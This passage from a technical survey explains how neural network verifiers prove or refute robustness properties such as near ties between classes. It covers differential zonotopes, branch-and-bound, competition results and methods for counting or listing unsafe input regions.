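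The symmetric version suits a system that refers an input to a person whenever the network's confidence is κ or less. It guarantees that the system never acts on two different classes for inputs within ε of each other. Formally, it is Leino and colleagues' condition with low confidence in place of "no decision". The asymmetric version is better if the system acts on all its predictions, because a low-confidence error then has the same effect as a confident one.

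### Tracking two inputs together

Analysing the two runs separately is imprecise. Suppose two inputs to the small network, x and y, differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. The value of x1 − x2 can then differ by at most 0.2 between the runs. The unit h1 replaces negative values with zero, which never increases a difference, so h1 also differs by at most 0.2. But a program that computes a separate range for each run finds only that h1 lies between 0 and 1 in each, so it can't rule out a difference of 1.

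Athavale, Teuber and colleagues avoid this with differential zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points you can reach by starting at a centre and adding several fixed directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. For example, 0.5 + 0.5a gives every number from 0 to 1 as a varies from −1 to 1. Layers that multiply by weights and add constants turn one zonotope exactly into another. A ReLU unit whose input may be positive or negative requires an approximation, and an extra direction accounts for the possible error.

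A differential zonotope keeps three linked descriptions: one for each run and one for the difference between them. For a single coordinate between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, they start with

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b

y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c

x − y = 0.05b − 0.05c.

The shared number a moves both inputs together, while b and c move them separately. These formulas describe exactly the pairs of numbers between 0 and 1 that differ by at most 0.1. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues proved this with the proof assistant Isabelle.

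Simpler starting points work less well. If x and y shared all their numbers, they would always be equal, and the program would miss real counterexamples. If they shared none, the difference between them could appear as large as 1, and the program would have to consider many pairs the property does not cover.

The program updates all three descriptions at every layer. At the output, it considers every pair of different classes, one leading the first run and the other leading the second. For each pair, it uses a linear program, which finds whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution, to check whether both classes could lead their runs by at least ln(κ / (1 − κ)). For the asymmetric property, the second class only has to lead by any margin. If no pair is possible, the property holds.

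If some combination remains possible, the program tests a candidate pair on the real network. If the pair is not a counterexample, the program halves the range of one of the numbers, such as a or b, and analyses both halves. Dividing the range of inputs instead could miss pairs with one input on each side of the cut.

### Results on four networks

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues implemented this method in a tool called TwoSafe and tested it on four networks. Law predicts whether a law student will pass the bar exam. LHC classifies particles at CERN, the European physics laboratory. ACAS Xu gives advice on avoiding aircraft collisions, and HAR recognises activities such as walking from sensor readings. The table shows the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe proved each property within two hours. The lowest threshold tested was 60%.

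| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | ε | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 60% | 60% |
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 90% | 80% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 70% | 60% |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 60% | 60% |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 99% | 90% |

For HAR, an ε of 0.01 is 1/200 of each sensor's range. At this distance and a threshold of 60%, TwoSafe found a real counterexample to the symmetric property. It reached no result at 70% or 80%, so the lowest threshold at which the property holds is between 60% and 90%.

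The 2024 tool solved only the Law network. On the others it ran out of time or memory, or returned pairs that were not real counterexamples. These came from its approximation of softmax. For five classes, the approximation's error can reach about 0.33 by the formula given earlier, although the 2026 paper gives 0.40.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues describe an advance from 15 ReLU units to 500. The 2024 paper mentions networks with up to 50 neurons, so the increase may be somewhat smaller. A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. TwoSafe proved the asymmetric property for HAR at ε = 0.001 in under three seconds at every threshold, but timed out on the much smaller LHC network at 60%, 70% and 80%. The HAR network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which is known to make other kinds of verification easier.

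The ACAS Xu result covers only part of the input space and took almost two hours at the lowest thresholds. It may also hold trivially, since both properties are automatically true if no admitted input has a confidence above κ. TwoSafe checked the centres of its zonotopes for confident inputs and found some for every network except ACAS Xu.

This can easily happen. In the small network, the highest confidence is about 55%, at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both properties therefore hold at κ = 60% for any ε, even one so large that every pair of inputs counts as close.

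### Inputs in the low-confidence zone

At a threshold of 60%, every output with a margin below ln 1.5, or about 0.405, is exempt. So all near ties with a tolerance of 0.1 are exempt at every threshold in the TwoSafe tests. The symmetric property places no requirement on them. The asymmetric property requires only that a near tie within ε of a confident input have the same class as that input.

Both properties set a minimum width for the low-confidence zone, because the confident regions of different classes must be far enough apart, but neither limits how large the zone can be. A network could satisfy both properties while being confident about a few unusual inputs and undecided about every ordinary photograph. The properties also don't distinguish ambiguous inputs from clear ones on which the network is undecided.

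The properties may cover too many confident inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen exempt inputs with a small margin from their global property, but point out that it still covers meaningless noise as well as recognisable images. A single pair of confidently classified noise images can therefore violate such a property, unless a precondition built from data excludes them.

Another global property does cover the low-confidence zone. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires a chosen score to differ by at most δ between any two inputs within ε of each other. A network with several classes can satisfy this even at a tie, because the property limits how much the score changes, not which class the network chooses. When ε = 0.05, every score in the small network changes by at most 0.1, including on the boundary.

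If the bound holds for every score, an input with a margin above 2δ keeps its class under any change of at most ε. For smaller margins, the property still limits how suddenly the scores can change, but it does not determine which class the network should choose. Fukuda and colleagues also track the difference between the two runs. When the result is too imprecise, they split the problem according to whether the difference at a chosen unit is positive or negative. On 817 verification problems, this method solved more cases than splitting on the units of each run separately.

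Measuring how much a network relies on the exemption requires counting the ordinary inputs that fall into the zone. Leino and colleagues treat "no decision" as an error on labelled images, both in training and in testing. A network that always output "no decision" would satisfy their global property but score 0%. In 2021, their network for handwritten digits scored 63% at a Euclidean distance of 1.58, so for 37% of the test images its answer was either wrong or not guaranteed.

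## How a verifier searches for a near tie

The user chooses which inputs to allow and writes the near tie as a set of inequalities on the scores. A verifier can then search for a near tie as it would for any other violation.

### The query as inequalities

For a tolerance τ, classes i and j are in a near tie if

−τ ≤ s_i − s_j ≤ τ, and

s_i ≥ s_k and s_j ≥ s_k for every other class k.

The second line ensures that i and j are the two leading classes. Since these can differ between inputs, the verifier must check every pair. With m classes there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for the small network, 45 for ten classes and 499,500 for a thousand. Each pair needs 2(m − 1) inequalities, for a total of 810 with ten classes and about 998 million with a thousand.

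The formula given earlier, "for every class i there is another class j with s_i < s_j + τ", needs only 90 comparisons for ten classes, but it is an "and" of "ors". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) says that competition files describe counterexamples as an "or" of "ands". Converting the formula mechanically means listing every way to choose one of the nine other classes for each of the ten, which gives 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, alternatives. The list of pairs is already an "or" of "ands" and has only 45 alternatives.

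The query is much simpler around a single image. Suppose class c has the highest score at a reference image and the precondition allows every input within ε of it. These inputs form a connected set, so if the network's scores are continuous, the top class can't change within the set without an exact tie somewhere in it. The set therefore contains no near ties exactly when c leads every other class by more than τ at every input. Checking this takes 9 comparisons for ten classes and 999 for a thousand.

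A verifier can search for a near tie with an ordinary local robustness query, which nearly every verifier supports. The user subtracts τ from the constant that the last layer adds to the score of c, then checks whether c still has the strictly highest score everywhere within ε of the reference image. A counterexample may be an input where another class leads by a wide margin, but then a near tie lies on the straight line between that input and the reference image.

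### Solving the small network by cases

Take the small network with the whole square admitted and a tolerance of 0.1, and write d for x1 − x2. The only nonlinear steps are the two hidden units, and which of them is active depends on the sign of d. If d is positive or zero, the scores are d, 0 and 0.2. If it is negative or zero, they are 0, −d and 0.2. Within each case the scores are linear, so each pair of classes gives a small set of linear inequalities:

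| Pair | x1 ≥ x2 | x2 ≥ x1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Near tie when d is between 0.1 and 0.3 | None: the scores differ by 0.2 |
| 2 and 3 | None: the scores differ by 0.2 | Near tie when −d is between 0.1 and 0.3 |
| 1 and 2 | None: class 2 scores below class 3 | None: class 1 scores below class 3 |

Two of the six problems have solutions, such as (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The bottom row shows that classes 1 and 2 never tie for the lead, because its two cases cover the whole square and neither has a solution.

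The same method works for any ReLU network. An activation pattern records which units are active, and *Learning to Split* points out that fixing the pattern reduces the network to a single affine map (one matrix multiplication and one added constant). The difficulty is that a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ patterns, so the aircraft network ACAS Xu, with 300 units, has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) notes that exact analysis of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

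### Computing ranges instead

Bound propagation computes a range for each unit, layer by layer, instead of listing the patterns. Around (0.9, 0.2) with ε = 0.1, d lies between 0.5 and 0.9, so the first unit is always active and the second never is. Class 1 scores at least 0.5, class 2 scores 0 and class 3 scores 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.3 and there is no near tie.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) states the general rule that the verifier finds the lowest value of the required quantity over all outputs the ranges allow. Here the quantity is the lead of class 1 minus the tolerance, and its lowest value is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. A positive value proves the property, but a negative value is inconclusive because the ranges may be too loose, as they are over the whole square, where they allow classes 1 and 2 to tie at 0.6, well above class 3.

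Modern verifiers use tighter bounds that keep some of the connection between units. If a unit's input can be positive or negative, they enclose its output between two straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the true curve, so for inputs from −1 to 1 it gives

h1 ≤ (1 + d)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − d)/2.

Together these bounds imply h1 + h2 ≤ 1, which rules out a tie above 0.5. But at d = 0 they allow both units to output 0.5, when the true output of both is 0. The verifier therefore has to return "unknown", even though the two cases were enough to settle the question.

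### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound combines splitting into cases with computing ranges. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole problem. If they are too loose, it splits the problem in two, usually by assuming that a chosen ReLU is active in one branch and inactive in the other. It recomputes the bounds in each branch and splits again where necessary.

In the small network, splitting on whether the first unit is active is enough to rule out a tie for the lead between classes 1 and 2. If the first unit is active, d is at least 0, so the second unit's input is at most 0 and class 2 scores 0. If the first unit is inactive, class 1 scores 0. In each case, one of the two classes scores below class 3's 0.2, so it cannot share the lead.

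*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains that the original query has a solution if and only if at least one branch has one. The number of branches can grow exponentially, but the verifier can use bounds to avoid much of the work. It doesn't need to split a unit whose range lies entirely on one side of zero, or to keep searching a branch whose bounds already rule out a violation.

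The order of splits matters too. In a worked example in *Learning to Split*, splitting on one unit first eliminates a branch immediately, while splitting on another first determines only which of two inputs is larger, so the verifier has to continue.

A verifier can also split the inputs. Suppose it cuts the small network's square into quarters, computes separate ranges in each, and cuts again wherever classes 1 and 2 might still tie for the lead. It needs 22 squares to prove what splitting on one unit proved with two cases. Input splitting does much worse with more inputs, since halving each pixel's range just once in a 784-pixel handwritten digit would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. The verifier PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and units on larger ReLU networks, according to its developers in the competition report.

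### Following the gradient

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a near tie without trying to prove anything. It starts from an admitted input and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the margin fastest, while staying within the admitted set. From (0.9, 0.2), the best direction lowers x1 and raises x2, and the search reaches the exact tie at (0.65, 0.45) after five steps of 0.05 in each coordinate.

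The same search fails from (0.5, 0.5). Both hidden units have an input of zero, where software usually treats the slope of a ReLU as zero. The search therefore has no direction to follow and stays at a margin of 0.2, even though (0.55, 0.45) is a near tie. Restarting from a random input would solve the problem, and practical searches restart many times. One competition benchmark's designers ran PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts to filter its images.

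If the admitted set contains the straight line between two inputs of different classes, a user can find a near tie without gradients by repeatedly halving the line and keeping the half whose ends belong to different classes. Between (0.9, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint (0.7, 0.35) belongs to class 1 with a margin of 0.15. The midpoint between that point and (0.5, 0.5) is (0.6, 0.425), which has a margin of only 0.025. Finding a near tie among all possible images is therefore easy for a network with continuous scores. A verifier is needed when someone wants to prove that the precondition excludes every near tie.

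### What each method can prove

Constraint solvers approach the problem from another direction. They treat the inputs, hidden values and scores as unknowns and the network's calculations as equations. An SMT solver such as Z3 handles logical combinations of these conditions, and a mixed-integer solver represents each ReLU's state as a variable that is either 0 or 1. Both consider cases internally, so their abilities match those of branch-and-bound:

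| Method | Can it find an unsafe input? | Can it prove there is none? |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint solving | Yes | Yes, with enough time |
| Bound propagation alone | No, unless every admitted input is unsafe | Yes, if the bounds are tight enough |
| Branch-and-bound on ReLU units | Yes | Yes, with enough time |
| Gradient search or sampling | Yes | No |

These answers assume exact arithmetic, and rounding errors can affect all of them.

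Two entrants in the 2026 competition give an idea of how much splitting adds. SuperSimple runs PGD and then bound propagation, with no branch-and-bound, while the winner, αβ-CROWN, uses all three. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182 (85%), but proved only 544 properties to the winner's 1,982 (27%). SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor (GPU), so the gap is not due to splitting alone. Still, the results suggest that simple methods find most of the known counterexamples, while proofs often require a search through cases.

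More seriously, sampling can miss a violation, so a tool that relies on it can wrongly report that a property holds. SobolBox, a 2025 entrant, evaluates a network at well-spread inputs, then tries to push the most extreme outputs further. If they stay within the limits, it reports that the property holds. Its developer calls these reports high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox reported 1,122 properties as holding, more than all but two of the other tools. Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 of its results as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. The count rose to 437 when they also accepted counterexamples that missed the required condition by up to a millionth.

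### DeepGlobal: searching for exact ties with Z3

DeepGlobal applies constraint solving directly to ties. Its 2023 implementation by Zhang and colleagues looks for an image that resembles class i and lies on the boundary with class j. It gives Z3 a variable for every pixel, hidden value and score, and then adds these constraints:

1. Every pixel lies between 0 and 1.
2. The hidden values and scores follow from the pixels under one fixed activation pattern.
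3. The hidden values have the signs that this pattern requires.
4. Classes i and j have equal scores, and no other class scores higher.
5. Every pixel differs by less than r from the prototype of class i, the decoded average image described earlier.

If Z3 finds a solution, the program saves it and moves on to the next pattern. It excludes the patterns it has already checked so it doesn't search the same region twice. It therefore saves at most one image per pattern and pair of classes, rather than the whole set of ties. The order of the pair matters because the image has to resemble class i, so ten classes give 90 ordered pairs instead of 45.

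This method solved the small network, but an ordinary ReLU network has far too many patterns to list. Sun and colleagues therefore designed the sliding-door network, which has fewer patterns. It divides the units of each layer into equal groups. The first group whose values are all positive is the "active door", and the network multiplies its values by a constant α greater than 1. The first group whose values are all negative is the "inactive door", and the network sets its values to zero. All other groups pass through unchanged.

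The pattern of a layer now depends only on which groups are the doors. With g groups there are g(g − 1) ways to have both doors, 2g ways to have only one and a single way to have neither, for a total of

g² + g + 1.

A layer of 100 units in 10 groups has 111 patterns, compared with 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, for a ReLU layer of the same size. The counts still multiply across layers, so three of these grouped layers have 111³, or about 1.4 million, patterns. Checking every pattern for all 90 ordered pairs would take about 123 million calls to Z3.

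Larger groups shorten the list further but make doors rarer. If the signs in a layer were independent coin flips, a group of 10 would be all positive about 0.1% of the time, and a layer with 10 such groups would have an active door only about 1% of the time. Without doors, the layer passes its values through unchanged and adds no nonlinearity. To counter this, Sun and colleagues add a penalty during training that encourages doors to form, and they report only a slight loss of accuracy compared with classic networks.

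The method therefore requires a network built and trained for it. A user with an existing ReLU classifier would have to replace the classifier or work through the exponentially long list.

The sliding doors also cause a problem for a search based on ties because they make the scores jump. Suppose α is 2 and the active door contains the values 0.01 and 5, which the network doubles to 0.02 and 10. If a tiny change to the input lowers the first value to −0.01, the group is no longer all positive, so the network passes it through unchanged and the second value drops from 10 to 5. One class can therefore overtake another without a tie, as in the traffic-sign networks, and DeepGlobal may find every exact tie but still miss parts of the boundary where the prediction changes.

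The restriction to images near a prototype replaced a slower method. Earlier versions of DeepGlobal first found any solution and then used an autoencoder to push it towards a recognisable image within the same region. Zhang and colleagues point out that some regions may contain no recognisable image and that the search for one can take very long. The prototype restriction consists of two simple inequalities per pixel, which Z3 can use from the start.

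They set the radius to 0.2 in experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. That radius probably excludes most real handwriting, because moving a pen stroke by a pixel or two can change some pixels from black to white, a difference of about 1. To cover more styles, they propose clustering the images of each class and computing a prototype for each cluster, so that a 7 with a crossbar and a 7 without one have separate prototypes.

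For each class, Zhang and colleagues first looked for a tie with the next class, such as 0 with 1, or 9 with 0. If Z3 did not find one within a time limit, they tried another class. They present example images for all ten classes of both datasets, including tied images and misclassified ones. The examples show that the constraints can produce recognisable images at a boundary. But because they moved on after a timeout instead of completing the search, the experiments don't establish that any pair of classes is free of ties. They also give no solving times or success rates, so the experiments don't show how large a network the method can handle.

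### Turning a compound condition into one inequality

Most verifiers work best with simple postconditions, but a near tie over several pairs of classes is a compound one. Afzal and colleagues therefore move the logic into the network by adding layers that compute a single number y from the scores, so the verifier only has to compare y with a constant.

For a plain "and", this takes one ReLU per inequality. Suppose class 1 of the small network should lead both other classes by at least 0.1. The added layer computes

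y = max(0, s2 − s1 + 0.1) + max(0, s3 − s1 + 0.1).

Each term is zero exactly when the corresponding lead is large enough, so the requirement holds if and only if y = 0. At (0.9, 0.2), both terms are zero. At (0.65, 0.45), where classes 1 and 3 tie at 0.2, the second term is 0.1, so y is positive.

A mixture of "and" and "or" is harder to encode. A sum of ReLUs is zero exactly when every inequality in an "and" holds, but an "or" needs a positive number to mean "true". Afzal and colleagues convert between these conventions by subtracting the result from a constant. They choose the constants using a small number η, which also determines the error.

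The near ties of the small network make a convenient example. Because one hidden unit is always zero, an input is a near tie with tolerance 0.1 exactly when h1 *or* h2 lies between 0.1 and 0.3. With η = 0.02, the method gives

v1 = max(0, 0.11 − h1) + max(0, h1 − 0.29)

v2 = max(0, 0.11 − h2) + max(0, h2 − 0.29)

y = max(0, 0.04 − v1) + max(0, 0.04 − v2).

Every near tie makes y at least 0.02. A verifier that proves y < 0.02 for all admitted inputs has therefore proved that none of them is a near tie. Here are three inputs:

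| Input | h1, h2 | v1, v2 | y | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2, 0 | 0, 0.11 | 0.04 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.7, 0 | 0.41, 0.11 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.81, 0.5) | 0.31, 0 | 0.02, 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The last row is a false alarm, because y reaches 0.02 although the margin is slightly above the tolerance. For conditions written as an "or" of "ands", Afzal and colleagues prove that a reported counterexample can miss each inequality by at most 2η. They use η = 0.0001, so this error is at most 0.0002, and they observed no false counterexamples in their experiments.

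They also hope that a single output will make gradient search available for compound conditions. The example suggests that this won't work everywhere. At (0.9, 0.2), y is zero and stays zero under any small change to the input, so its gradient gives no direction towards a near tie. A smaller η further shrinks the region in which y changes.

To find near ties, added layers can instead compute the margin between the two highest scores. They can go through the scores one at a time, keeping track of the highest and second highest so far. Since max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b), each update needs only a few ReLUs. The total for m classes is 2m − 3, or 17 for ten classes and 1,997 for a thousand. The calculation is exact and doesn't require a list of class pairs. The margin also has a useful gradient at most inputs. Experiments are needed to show whether verifiers can handle this long chain of ReLUs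 efficiently.

Adding layers has also made up for a limitation of the file format. Ladner and colleagues describe the first version of VNN-LIB as unable to express properties with linear arithmetic, which a tolerance on the difference between two scores requires. One competition benchmark therefore includes such calculations in the network. VNN-LIB 2.0 removes this limitation.

### Marabou and αβ-CROWN

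Afzal and colleagues tested their added layers on 8,870 benchmarks, each a network paired with a property. The underlying set has 458 queries, which include the ones described earlier on digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs, plus 18 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The 8,870 benchmarks presumably come from repeating these queries with different properties, thresholds and verifiers.

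One experiment compared αβ-CROWN with Marabou, a constraint-based verifier that accepts compound conditions directly. Marabou ran out of memory on many of the larger networks, so the comparison covers only the handwritten digits, with networks of 512 to 1,536 ReLU units. Marabou did better with the added layers than with conditions entered directly, but αβ-CROWN with the added layers did better than both.

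The comparison between the two versions of Marabou is the better evidence for the encoding, because they differ only in the encoding. αβ-CROWN's advantage may come mostly from its gradient search and bounds. αβ-CROWN has no interface for entering these conditions directly, so there is no equivalent test of how much the added layers contribute to its performance.

The benchmarks also show how much harder a compound condition is to verify. The table gives the share of queries on which αβ-CROWN timed out, for ordinary robustness and three variants based on sets of top classes. "Top-2" requires the two leading classes to remain the same pair. "Relaxed top-2" also accepts an unchanged leading class, and the affinity version adds the user's list of acceptable confusions.

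| Property | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robustness | 10% | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Top-2 | 8.5% | 41.3% | 32.1% |
| Relaxed top-2 | 7.8% | 39.3% | 32.2% |
| Affinity | 3.3% | 37.4% | 29.6% |

The compound conditions caused no extra timeouts on the small digit networks but roughly tripled them on the larger CIFAR-10 networks. On an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, 11 of the 18 queries timed out even for ordinary robustness.

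Relaxed robustness is the closest of these properties to a search for near ties, but it uses the near-tie formula to excuse a change of class. Its timeouts fell as the confidence threshold rose, and on the digits they disappeared at thresholds of 80% and above. Afzal and colleagues attribute this to the smaller search space, since a higher threshold excuses more outputs. Raising the tolerance in a query that forbids near ties would not have the same effect, because it makes more outputs unsafe. Around a single image, however, adjusting the constant in the last layer avoids the compound condition, so the timeout rates for ordinary robustness are probably the better guide.

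### The networks that verifiers can handle

The annual competition gives a broader view of what verifiers can do. In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. The networks varied enormously in size and purpose:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
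| ViT | Photographs, with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR100 | Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| TLL Verify Bench | Artificial functions | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| VGGNet16 | ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 150,000 |

Other benchmarks included image generators, a simplified object detector, and classifiers for malware and sentences. αβ-CROWN won by solving 2,575 regular queries. It found counterexamples for 1,082 of them and proofs for the other 1,493. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437 solved. Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best tools were converging on branch-and-bound with linear bounds computed on GPUs.

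That was still true in 2026, when αβ-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 regular queries, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108, and the organisers counted none of its results as incorrect. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The 94% success rate depends on the networks, the size of the allowed changes and the time limits that benchmark designers choose, so a verifier may not solve 94% of the queries a user might ask. Tools may also leave most queries about a network unsolved even if it appears in the competition. The VGGNet16 queries, for example, range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values.

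How a network is trained can affect verification time more than its size does. Ladner and colleagues report a test of αβ-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, with 10,000 queries per classifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Overall, 5% of queries timed out. For the wider of two CIFAR-10 designs, 14.3% timed out when the network was trained and tested for changes of up to 2/255, but only 1.3% when it was trained and tested for changes of up to 8/255. The network trained for larger changes classified only 58% of unchanged images correctly, compared with 85% for the other, so its training had apparently produced a simpler function that was easier to verify.

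Queries in the image benchmarks cover small neighbourhoods of particular images. Queries that cover an entire input space appear mainly for networks with very few inputs, such as the safety certificates in the cersyve benchmark, which have two to six inputs. Searching for near ties around a given photograph is therefore close to what current verifiers handle routinely, but searching across every realistic photograph goes far beyond the competition's image benchmarks.

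## Finding and measuring the whole set of unsafe inputs

A counterexample proves that a query fails, but it gives little idea of how many other inputs fail. With a tolerance of 0.1, a verifier might return (0.6, 0.4) for the small network, where near ties fill 32% of the square. Multiplying every score by ten shrinks that share to 3.2%, but the verifier might still return the same input. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2024), point out that this makes it hard to choose between two networks. If a verifier finds a counterexample for each, one network may fail only in a small patch and the other in patches all over the input space.

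For near ties, the margin gives a minimum size for the patch. With the Lipschitz constant L from earlier, every admitted input within (τ − m)/L of a near tie with margin m is also a near tie. Around (0.6, 0.4) this distance is 0.05, which guarantees an unsafe square of side 0.1, or 1% of the input space. With 784 pixels instead of two inputs, a cube of side 0.1 would fill only 10⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the space, which is too small to be useful. If only exact ties count as unsafe, there is no minimum size, and a counterexample can be a single point.

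### Counting unsafe inputs

In 2023, Marzari and colleagues defined the problem of counting every input that meets the precondition and violates the postcondition. They express the answer as a violation rate:

violation rate = number of unsafe inputs / number of admitted inputs.

Both numbers are infinite in a continuous space, so one counts points on a fine grid or compares volumes. On a grid with steps of 0.01, 3,402 of the 10,201 points in the small network's square are near ties, a rate of 33.3%. The rate gets closer to 32% on finer grids.

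Finding one unsafe input is NP-complete, and counting them all is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has. The proof turns a logical formula into a network so that each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one unsafe input. Counting the unsafe inputs also reveals whether any exist, so counting is at least as hard as finding one. Even an estimate guaranteed to be within a constant factor of the true count would reveal this, because it would have to be zero whenever the true count is zero.

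The exact method uses a verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains an unsafe input and whether it contains a safe one. If the box contains only one kind, the program classifies the whole box as safe or unsafe. If it contains both, the program halves the box and checks each half. At the end, it adds up the sizes of the unsafe boxes. In the small network, one pair of checks is enough to classify the box with x1 at least 0.7 and x2 at most 0.3, but boxes that cross the slanted edge of a near-tie band keep splitting until they reach the resolution of the grid.

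CountingProVe, the faster program in the same paper, estimates the rate in rounds:

1. Try to count exactly, with a time limit of a fraction of a second.
2. If the time runs out, sample some unsafe inputs and cut the box so that about half of them lie on each side.
3. Keep one side at random, discard the other and return to step 1.

Suppose that a round makes s cuts, and that the remaining box has a violation rate r and fills a share v of the original volume. The estimate is then

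2^(s − β) · r · v.

Each unsafe input had a 2^(−s) chance of surviving the cuts, so multiplying by 2^s gives the right answer on average. The small positive number β makes the average slightly too low. By Markov's inequality, one round's estimate then exceeds the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). The program returns the lowest estimate from t rounds, which is too high only if every round's estimate is too high, so the probability of an overestimate is at most 2^(−βt).

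Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02 and t = 350, so the lower bound is correct with a probability of at least 99.2%. Applying the same method to the safe inputs gives an upper bound with the same guarantee. They claim 99.2% confidence for the whole interval, but either bound can fail, so the guaranteed probability that both are correct is 98.4%.

The guarantee holds wherever the program cuts, but the location of the cut affects how close the bound is to the true rate. Cutting the small network's square at x1 = 0.5 puts half of the near ties on each side, and either side gives an estimate of 31.6%. Cutting at x1 = 0.3 puts a quarter of them on the left, so a round returns either 15.8% or 47.3%. After many rounds the lowest estimate is almost certainly 15.8%, which is a correct lower bound but only half the true rate.

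The table shows some of the results. The ACAS Xu rows concern the property that "clear of conflict" should not get the highest score when an intruder is distant and much slower. Of the 45 networks in that aircraft system, 34 violate this property.

| Network | Inputs | Exact count | CountingProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2_20 | 2 | 20.78% in 234 minutes | 19.7% to 22.6% in 42 minutes |
| Model 5_09 | 5 | No result in 24 hours | 8.4% to 13.2% in 122 minutes |
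| Model 10_76 | 10 | No result in 24 hours | 74.3% to 77.2% in 300 minutes |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | No result in 24 hours | 0.45% to 5.01% in 246 minutes |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 | 5 | No result in 24 hours | 2.35% to 5.22% in 240 minutes |

One proposed use of the rate is to pick the safest of several networks. In the paper's main results, the intervals for all five ACAS Xu networks overlap between 2.35% and 3.43%, so they are too wide to show which network is safest.

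Random sampling does much better on this problem. For ACAS Xu 2.1, the 2024 paper reports that sampling a million random inputs took 0.6 seconds, on a different computer, and found that 0.75% were unsafe. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, puts that estimate within about 0.16 percentage points of the true share with 99% confidence. Sampling fails when unsafe inputs are very rare. If one in ten million inputs is unsafe, a million samples have a 90% chance of missing them all, and only a verifier can show that they exist or rule them out.

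### Listing the unsafe regions

An engineer who wants to know which inputs to avoid or to add to the training data needs a description of the unsafe set, not just its share of the inputs. Producing an exact description is at least as hard as counting, because the volumes of its non-overlapping regions can be added to get the total.

The small network's near ties form two diagonal bands, which a few inequalities describe exactly. Most listing programs return boxes with sides parallel to the axes, because a range for each input is easy to read, but such boxes fit diagonal bands badly. Sixteen squares of side 0.1 fit inside the two bands and cover half their area. Filling the gaps with 32 squares of half that width raises the coverage to 75%, and adding 64 even smaller ones raises it to 87.5%, but no finite number of boxes inside the bands can cover them completely.

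The 2024 program, ε-ProVe, tests a box by running the network on 3,500 random inputs from it. If all of them are safe, or all are unsafe, it labels the box accordingly. Otherwise it halves the box and tests each half, stopping at a minimum size. The guarantee is probabilistic, because if less than a fraction R of a box is safe, the chance that n random inputs are all safe is below Rⁿ. With R = 99.5%, 1,379 samples bring this chance below 0.1% for one box. With 3,500 samples, the chance of making this error on any of 10,000 boxes is still below 0.1%.

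For ACAS Xu 2.1, ε-ProVe listed 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds. They covered 97.47% of the admitted inputs, while the safe share estimated by sampling was 99.25%. By that estimate, the boxes missed safe inputs with more than twice the volume of the unsafe inputs, so most of the inputs outside the boxes are safe and it would be wrong to treat them all as unsafe.

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, try to get shorter lists with a method called RF-ProVe. It labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network, then trains many shallow decision trees to predict the labels. A decision tree splits on one input variable at a time, so each of its final groups is a box. RF-ProVe collects the boxes whose training inputs all have the wanted label. If a box contains fewer than 1,379 training inputs, RF-ProVe tests it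 with 1,379 new samples and discards it if any sample lacks the wanted label. The method stops when the remaining boxes cover enough of the target region.

The tests compared it with ε-ProVe and with PREMAP, which proves every region it returns. Each task was to list the inputs for which a controller gives certain actions the highest score, so none involved finding near ties.

| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Wrongly included | Time |
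|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
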